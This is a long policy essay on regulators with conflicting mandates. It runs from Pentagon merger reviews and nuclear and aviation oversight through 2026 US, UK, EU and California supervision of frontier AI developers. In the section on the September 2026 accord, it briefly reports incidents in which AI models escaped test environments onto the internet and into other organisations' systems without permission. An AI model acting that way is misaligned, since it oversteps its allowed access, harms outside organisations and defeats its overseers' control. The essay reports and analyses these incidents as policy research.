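The Pentagon finally opposed a large merger when Lockheed Martin planned to buy Northrop Grumman. The new company would have received 28% of the Pentagon's combined spending on procurement and research. The Justice Department sued to block the merger on 23 March 1998. It was the largest merger the federal government had ever challenged, according to the department's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase* (1998).

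The two companies competed directly in some products, such as radar and sonar. They also supplied components for each other's products, which worried officials just as much. A company that builds both aircraft and radars can put its own radar in its aircraft even when another company makes a better one. Outside suppliers then lose sales and may leave the market, and the in-house radar division has little reason to improve. The Department of Justice's complaint quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen, who saw "an unprecedented combination of horizontal and vertical problems".

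Lockheed offered to sell businesses worth up to $1 billion so that it could merge with Northrop, but the government wanted more, and Lockheed abandoned the merger in July (CNN Money, *Lockheed calls off merger*, 1998). Joel Klein, who ran the Antitrust Division, said in *On the Abandonment of the Lockheed Northrop Transaction* (1998) that the Justice and Defense Departments had been united, and he thanked the Pentagon for its help with the case. His predecessors in the 1940s had spent much of their time defending their cases against the military.

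In 1998 Gansler insisted that the lawsuit was not a change of policy and that consolidation should probably continue. About ten years later he led another Defense Science Board task force, which warned that consolidation had to stop and might already have gone too far to avert a "coming crisis", FlightGlobal reported. Mergers are harder to reverse than to prevent, and the task force did not propose breaking up the five largest contractors.

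When Lockheed Martin was buying Sikorsky, the maker of Black Hawk helicopters, in 2015, the antitrust agencies had little reason to object because the two companies' products barely overlapped. But Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, was worried about the size and power of the largest contractors, and he wanted Congress to give officials new legal tools to preserve a variety of suppliers. The FTC and the Justice Department answered in 2016 that existing law was good enough, and Congress gave the Pentagon no veto over mergers.

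The Pentagon has not been consistent, though. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only companies then launching its large satellites, combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The FTC expected this to harm competition but accepted it, with conditions, after the Pentagon said that more reliable access to space would outweigh the harm.

SpaceX ended ULA's monopoly. It had developed its Falcon 9 rocket partly with money from NASA, the civilian space agency, and it also launched satellites for private companies. In 2014 it sued the Air Force for ordering a large batch of launches from ULA without competition. The Air Force settled, certified the Falcon 9 in 2015, and in 2016 gave SpaceX a contract for about $83 million to launch a navigation satellite. The Air Force said the price was about 40% below what it had been paying ULA, even though ULA did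 not bid. The Pentagon had been just as powerful a buyer before SpaceX arrived, but it had no alternative supplier.

### Can a powerful buyer do without antitrust law?

The Pentagon is close to being a monopsonist, or single dominant buyer, of missiles, submarines and fighter aircraft. Carril and Duggan think this is the most likely reason that costs did not rise. A contractor that overcharges risks losing contracts for years, and it has few other customers. The Pentagon can also inspect a supplier's accounts, pay a second company to start production, or buy from an ally. In 1998 its director of procurement, Eleanor Spector, said it had "a whole menu of things" it could do to create competition. If the Pentagon's power as a buyer does keep costs down, antitrust law may add little.

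The Defense Science Board concluded in 1994 that these powers were no substitute for competition. An auditor can find out what a company spent, but not what a competitor would have charged or invented. If next year's price depends on this year's costs, a company without competitors may gain by letting its costs rise.

The judge who blocked the merger of ammunition makers in 1992 had reached a similar conclusion. Alliant Techsystems was trying to buy its only competitor for a type of tank ammunition. An assistant secretary of the Army testified that the Army could protect itself against large price increases, though he admitted he knew nothing about this programme. A Pentagon auditor testified that audits were a poor substitute for competition. The judge believed the auditor and found that the merger could raise the cost of the contract by 5% to 23%.

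Even a strong buyer benefits from a second seller. Suppose a radar system is worth $200 million to the military, one company can make it for $100 million, and another can make it for $120 million. If both bid, the price cannot rise much above $120 million. If they merge, the government and the merged company have to bargain over the $100 million difference between the system's value and its cost. The government would need to win more than four fifths of that difference to pay less than $120 million. A merger that lowered costs would make this easier, but only if the company passed on the savings.

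A buyer's bargaining power also depends on being able to refuse to buy. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*, which criticises the Biden administration's interventions in defence mergers, stresses that the Pentagon must avoid any interruption to its supplies. That is a reason to keep suppliers healthy, but it also means that the Pentagon cannot credibly threaten to stop buying submarines from a company that has no competitor.

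Carril and Duggan's results cannot show that antitrust law was unnecessary, because antitrust agencies had already reviewed the four mergers they studied and let them go ahead. The agencies stopped the merger that worried them most. According to GAO, they also found problems in some mergers, which led to remedies. Costs might have risen more if nobody had been able to block a merger.

### Why AI developers are different

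The Pentagon's buying power, which may have held down the cost of weapons, would be much weaker in AI. Sales to the American government made up about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue when Carril and Duggan wrote. Frontier AI developers earn most of their money from private customers, so one could lose every military contract and keep most of its business. The government therefore could not count on its purchases to discipline a merged company. Private customers would have even less protection, since none of them can audit a developer's costs or pay for a second developer.

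Private demand also weakens the case for encouraging mergers. The Pentagon accepted defence mergers because its budget was collapsing and it was paying for half-empty factories. Demand for AI is growing, and developers are short of computing capacity. A new developer can also find customers without waiting for the government to award a contract, as SpaceX partly did.

For safety, the most important gap in the defence evidence is whether weaker competition lowers quality. Carril and Duggan point out that a contractor facing less competition might cut back on field testing instead of raising its price, but they could not tell from their data whether any did. The military at least tests the weapons it buys, and its own soldiers suffer if the weapons fail. A company that buys access to an AI model would soon notice a higher price, but it might never notice that the developer had spent less time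 testing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The people who lost power in such an attack might not be the developer's customers.

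## Regulators that also promote their industry: nuclear power and aviation

The Pentagon tests the weapons its soldiers use, but people who live near a nuclear plant or board an airliner depend on a regulator for their safety. The American government also wanted companies in both industries to succeed, partly for the country's standing in the world. An agency that must both promote and police an industry has a double mandate.

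An agency that also promotes the industry it regulates is more likely to give too little weight to evidence that would slow the industry down than to decide that safety is unimportant. Suppose a year of extra tests would cost $50 million and remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The tests are worth doing because they avoid an expected loss of $100 million. But an agency that Congress judges by the industry's growth might treat the delay as if it cost $150 million, and skip the tests. The delay is also certain and immediate, while the accident will probably never happen. If the agency keeps its doubts secret, nobody outside it can challenge the decision.

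### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, which it used mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. The AEC now had to keep making weapons, encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from it.

Congress wanted nuclear power quickly, though not because the country needed the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), written when Walker was the nuclear regulator's official historian, attributes the urgency largely to a fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won.

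The AEC needed private companies to win this race, but they were reluctant because nuclear electricity would cost more than electricity from coal for years and an accident could ruin a company. The AEC offered them research, subsidies and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years. Its commissioners also worried that too many rules would drive companies away.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. In June, while the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking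 ceremony.

Murray, who had warned of the race with the Soviet Union, was uneasy enough to tell Congress what the experts had concluded. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if it stayed confidential. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

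The AEC's permit did require the company to settle the experts' doubts before operating the reactor, and the AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the panel. Still, even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports new reactors, cites the case as an example of the conflict between promotion and regulation. The reactor, Fermi 1, began operating, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

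Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by making the AEC publish the panel's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed both changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and the bill added $500 million of government cover. General Electric had said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago without such a law. Its threat shows how much power a supplier had over an agency that needed it. Congressional staff also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people to an agency that only regulated.

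### Doubts about emergency cooling

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers were designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one larger than about 200. Reactor fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Experts expected the containment building around a small reactor to hold the radioactive material, but by 1967 an AEC task force accepted that the building around a large one might not. Safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which is supposed to flood the reactor with water.

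The AEC had done little to test these systems. It was building a test reactor in Idaho, but the project was chronically late, and the AEC diverted money from it and other safety research to the breeder programme. The AEC's regulatory staff and the advisory committee both complained. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long instead of the usual 144. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

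The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result proved little about real plants, but it did show that the AEC's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its overseers in Congress, while a task force worked on the problem. The news would have come at a bad time, because utilities were demanding faster licences and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. Seaborg also asked the budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before.

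In June 1971 the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling, which would force some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests became public, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its critics' doubts about the rules. The AEC then held public hearings that took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, pointed out that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

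The AEC may have been right that the plants were safe enough to keep running. A federal appeals court upheld its refusal to shut down or slow twenty of them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The same court had ruled against the AEC in 1971, saying that its reading of an environmental law made "a mockery of the Act", so it was not deferring to the agency out of habit. But the judges decided only that the refusal was not arbitrary, not whether the cooling systems would work. The AEC was also strict in some other areas. In June 1971 it proposed design targets that would cut the radioactive releases allowed from plants about a hundredfold, despite industry protests.

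Overwork can explain some of the AEC's failings, but not why it hid test results from Congress. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. The agency's lack of knowledge was also partly a result of its own decisions, since it had taken money from the research that would have reduced it.

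### The split of 1974 and Three Mile Island

Seaborg's successor, James Schlesinger, told the industry in October 1971 not to expect the AEC to fight its battles, and said the agency's job was to be a referee. A new chairman could change how the agency interpreted its double mandate without a change in the law, though critics remained distrustful.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its two successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an agency for energy research, began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Nixon had asked for the reorganisation after the oil crisis because he hoped to license plants faster.

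Walker thinks the split helped, because the NRC had the final word on safety and nobody responsible for developing reactors could easily overrule it. In January 1979, for example, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of an AEC-commissioned study, which rated the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with fires, dam failures and other dangers.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, only about 15 escaped. The emergency cooling worked once the operators restored the flow, although this was a slow leak rather than the burst pipe the AEC's critics had worried about.

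*The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" had survived in the NRC. An NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". In 1975 the NRC had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed them, and their absence added to the confusion during the 1979 accident. The inquiry also criticised the practice of leaving the full safety review until a plant was nearly ready to operate. By then its owner had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make officials reluctant to order major changes. Vance and his colleagues had relied on the same practice when they approved Fermi 1.

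Other failures had less to do with promotion. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant also turned off the emergency cooling during an incident. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978, got no response for about five months, then bypassed his superiors and went to two commissioners. They met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, had written an urgent warning 13 months before the accident, but no new instructions reached the operators. The NRC's main inspector for Three Mile Island had recently completed an inspection there by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

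Removing the duty to promote nuclear power was therefore not enough to make the regulator effective. But four years is a short time to judge by, and the NRC had inherited the AEC's staff, rules and half-built plants. The NRC changed more after the accident than it had after the split. It stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened the requirements for training operators, and set up an office to study data from operating plants.

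Political pressure on the NRC has since come mainly from people who think it is too slow. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a study by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP), covers efforts to reform the agency from 1979 to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's Executive Order 14300. Not all of the changes weakened safety rules. EIRP (2026) describes the inspection system the NRC introduced in 2000 as its first comprehensive attempt to base oversight on risk and plant performance.

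Trump's May 2025 order requires the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. This restores part of the double mandate, partly for national security reasons. A serious argument in its favour is that a regulator that answers only for reactor accidents has little reason to count the people who die from coal smoke because a nuclear plant opened late. The AEC's experience suggests that officials who weigh these benefits against safety should at least have to publish the safety evidence.

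### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify each new model as safe, authorises some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf while they continue to work for Boeing. The FAA therefore doesn't have to employ enough engineers to check everything itself.

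In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Faulty readings from this sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

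Most of the evidence on how the FAA missed the danger comes from an 18-month congressional investigation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

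The authorised representatives did not make up for this. In 2013 one agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA review and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later led to the crashes, but nobody passed them on to the FAA.

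The investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other design questions. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not act on safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much certification work to industry.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which may be true but would not show that the rules were adequate.

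A formal double mandate cannot be the main explanation here, because Congress dropped most of the language telling the FAA to promote aviation after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996. A promotional attitude may have persisted at the FAA, as it did at the NRC. The other two possible causes, dependence on a single company and a lack of expertise, are hard to separate. The FAA delegated work partly because it lacked engineers, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. Boeing's secrecy is another cause, because even a well-staffed agency with no stake in the company might have missed a danger that the company hid.

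The reaction to the second 737 MAX crash is a weak test of whether dependence on Boeing mattered. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Their regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, and Europe has a rival manufacturer, Airbus. But the FAA followed within three days of the crash, and none of these regulators had grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Although Boeing had no American rival, it still faced foreign competition, and the investigators blamed much of its haste on pressure to match a new Airbus model.

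In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA. It also let the FAA reject the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. The agency could still restrict the one manufacturer it depended on, though it took this step only after another accident.

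### Why naval reactors have a good record

The US Navy's reactor programme seems to contradict the theory of the double mandate. One organisation develops the reactors, sets the safety standards and enforces them, largely in secret and with very few suppliers. BWX Technologies, formerly Babcock & Wilcox, now makes all of the reactors. Yet according to official testimony quoted by Paradies (2025), who teaches accident investigation, the programme has run for 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and radiation from the reactors has never harmed anyone aboard the ships.

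The naval record is limited evidence that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones, because much of the evidence comes from the programme itself and civilian accidents have also been rare. American civilian power plants have run for roughly as many reactor-years as naval reactors, with two well-known accidents in which fuel melted, at Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island. If civilian and naval reactors were equally safe, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both accidents were civilian. But the naval record is strong evidence that a double mandate need not lead to disaster.

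Comparing it with the civilian cases also helps to separate the three possible causes.

| Case | Duty to promote | Few suppliers | Lack of staff or knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC and Fermi 1, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Knowledge | Permit granted despite experts' doubts |
| AEC and emergency cooling, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Both | Test results withheld |
| NRC before Three Mile Island, 1979 | Removed in 1974 | Yes | Both | Warnings missed |
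| FAA and the 737 MAX, 2017 | Mostly removed in 1996 | Yes, one American maker | Both | Fatal flaw missed |
| Naval reactors | Yes | Yes | No | No reactor accidents reported |

In all five cases the agency depended on few suppliers, so comparing them cannot show how much that mattered, only that it does not always cause failure. A lack of staff or knowledge fits the results best, but five cases are very few, and after an accident investigators can nearly always find something that officials should have known. The evidence for the double mandate comes instead from what officials said and did. Vance said openly why he was approving a reactor whose safety was in doubt, and the AEC hid its test results when they threatened programmes it was promoting. The double mandate therefore explains the AEC's secrecy better than it explains the later accidents.

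The naval programme needed unusual conditions to build its expertise. Hyman Rickover, the officer who led it from the 1940s until 1982, also held a post at the AEC, so he had authority over both the Navy's reactors and the laboratories that designed them. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes him as abrasive, unforgiving of mediocrity and widely despised in the Navy and the defence industry. But Congress admired him, and its support helped him resist people who wanted reactors sooner or more cheaply. When he retired, President Reagan signed an order that gave his successors similar powers. The director serves for eight years, longer than any other standard assignment in the American military, and is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal.

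Military control alone did not make reactors safe. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Trained operators also depend on the organisation around them. Devanney notes in *TMI Lessons* that the operators at Three Mile Island were all Navy veterans, but they were working with confusing procedures in a control room where more than 100 alarms went off within minutes.

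The programme also has a strong interest in safety, because its own sailors live beside the reactors and the Navy could lose a ship in a serious accident. In a civilian industry, much of the harm from an accident falls on people who neither own nor run the plant. NASA (2003) studied the naval programme to learn how it kept reactors safe, but the Navy cautioned that its lessons might not suit organisations with different missions, cultures and leaders.

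They would be especially hard to apply to AI. The Navy can refuse a reactor until it is satisfied, and the manufacturer cannot sell that reactor to anyone else. A frontier AI developer whose model failed a government test could still sell the model to millions of private customers, unless the law let the testers block its release.

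## The government as customer and supervisor of AI developers

At the end of 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to submit a frontier model for testing before releasing it, and no federal agency has specific authority to block a model that fails. Federal supervision depends on agreements that developers can leave. Many of the officials involved also buy the models or work to keep American developers ahead of foreign ones.

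### Testing by agreement

The government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

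CAISI still tests models under its new mandate. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. But Lutnick also told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This gives CAISI a double mandate like the Atomic Energy Commission's, on a smaller scale. A frank CAISI report on a dangerous American model would give those governments a reason to regulate.

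In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. After the institute was renamed CAISI, one of its most detailed public reports was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose models it found less capable and less secure than American ones. One would expect such a report from an agency with a stake in American success, but CAISI may also have chosen DeepSeek because anyone can download its weights, so testing them did not require the company's cooperation.

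In spring 2026, CAISI agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. These agreements and those from 2024 covered four of the five leading American developers. CAISI still could not demand a model or delay a release, and its staff work for a Commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites the call in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove "onerous regulations". The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of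 WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. An intelligence agency that receives a model before its release could use it as a customer as well as test it.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have made testing compulsory for advanced AI models. The bill would have created a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and made developers pay at least $1 million a day if they released an advanced model without taking part. Congress has not passed it. A year after the bill was introduced, Congress was still at an impasse over AI and Trump still opposed federal legislation, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.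 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made the House's own earlier proposals obsolete.

### Supervision by California, Britain and the European Union

California has gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

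Like CAISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and relies on voluntary agreements. It dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and Superintelligence reports that the British agreement was deliberately broader in scope.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The European Commission, which includes the office, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

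| Supervisor | Answers to | Can demand documents or tests | Can order a model off the market | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce secretary | No | No | None |
| California's attorney general | State voters | Some documents | No | $1 million per violation |
| UK AI Security Institute | A British minister | No | No | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover |

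The AI Office is not fully independent either, since the Commission also wants a strong European AI industry. But most of the leading developers it supervises are American, so it has less reason to protect them, just as European aviation regulators had less reason to protect Boeing. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office has no authority over the uses that most concern security agencies.

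### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies were the five leading AI developers, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also make models, did not sign.

The accord followed a series of accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

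The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the short text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
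2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

In the third layer, an auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, but does not have to judge whether they are strict enough. Suppose a developer's policy is to release any model that refuses 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If the company measures refusals accurately and follows its policy, the auditor can approve, even if helping with the remaining 10% would be disastrous. The company also chooses the auditor, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

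In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules. Her question is still a good one, because a developer could choose a lenient auditor if nobody checked the auditors.

The accord contained no dates, but officials and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline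 for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start work before there are minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

A company that misses these deadlines faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the complexity of frontier models makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. That difficulty is a reason to give outside examiners more staff and better access, but it is also a real obstacle. The FAA's delegation of work to Boeing's employees began with the same difficulty.

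The accord's supporters can point out that it got five rival developers to accept the same outline of controls while Congress passed nothing. The accord also mentions possible future laws, but the signatories and officials disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

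A public promise can have legal consequences even without a penalty clause. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, for example by claiming to have passed an audit that never took place. Investors can sue too, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, such as Anthropic. But these lawsuits would only punish false statements, so a company could avoid them by admitting that it had missed a deadline.

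The FTC might also hesitate to sue because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump created it on 4 October "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They all report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not explain the task force's powers when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

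This body agreed the December deadlines with the companies. Its mission is to promote the industry, and it has no known power to police it. Ferguson's membership may matter most for competition, because he heads an antitrust agency and now helps to lead an effort whose success depends on the companies his agency investigates. He works on it beside intelligence and defence officials. In the 1940s and 1950s, such officials worked in a different department from the antitrust lawyers and had to send them their objections.

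### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has more influence as a customer than as a tester. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers. Its contracts still forbade using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion in the dispute that followed.

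In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a security risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

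The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which are military contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to train and run its models.

Hegseth's formal decision on 3 March was narrower. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency exclude a supplier if someone might sabotage or manipulate its products to disrupt the agency's systems. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from department systems within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in those systems either, but could keep using it in their other work.

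The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company should not have a veto. It said it had no plans for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human oversight. It also feared that a supplier with its own objections might restrict or alter a model that troops were relying on. This fear is more reasonable for an AI model than for a rifle, because a developer can change a model after selling access to it.

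Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. It also said that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. The government can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans' movements and internet use, and AI could combine this data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic objected to. The company also said that the government was using a law against sabotage to punish it for a contract dispute.

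The dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and related measures on 26 March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But challenges to decisions under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was considering its options.

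The majority considered whether the Pentagon had enough support for its decision under the 2018 law. No court has decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. The delay also mattered, as it did for Qualcomm. Even a victory for Anthropic would have come three weeks after 2 September, when the 180 days allowed for removing Claude would have run out.

Rival suppliers quickly took Anthropic's place. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said that its contract and technical safeguards would still prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and had it amended. By May the Pentagon had agreements with several other companies, including Google. But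 Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did dozens of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

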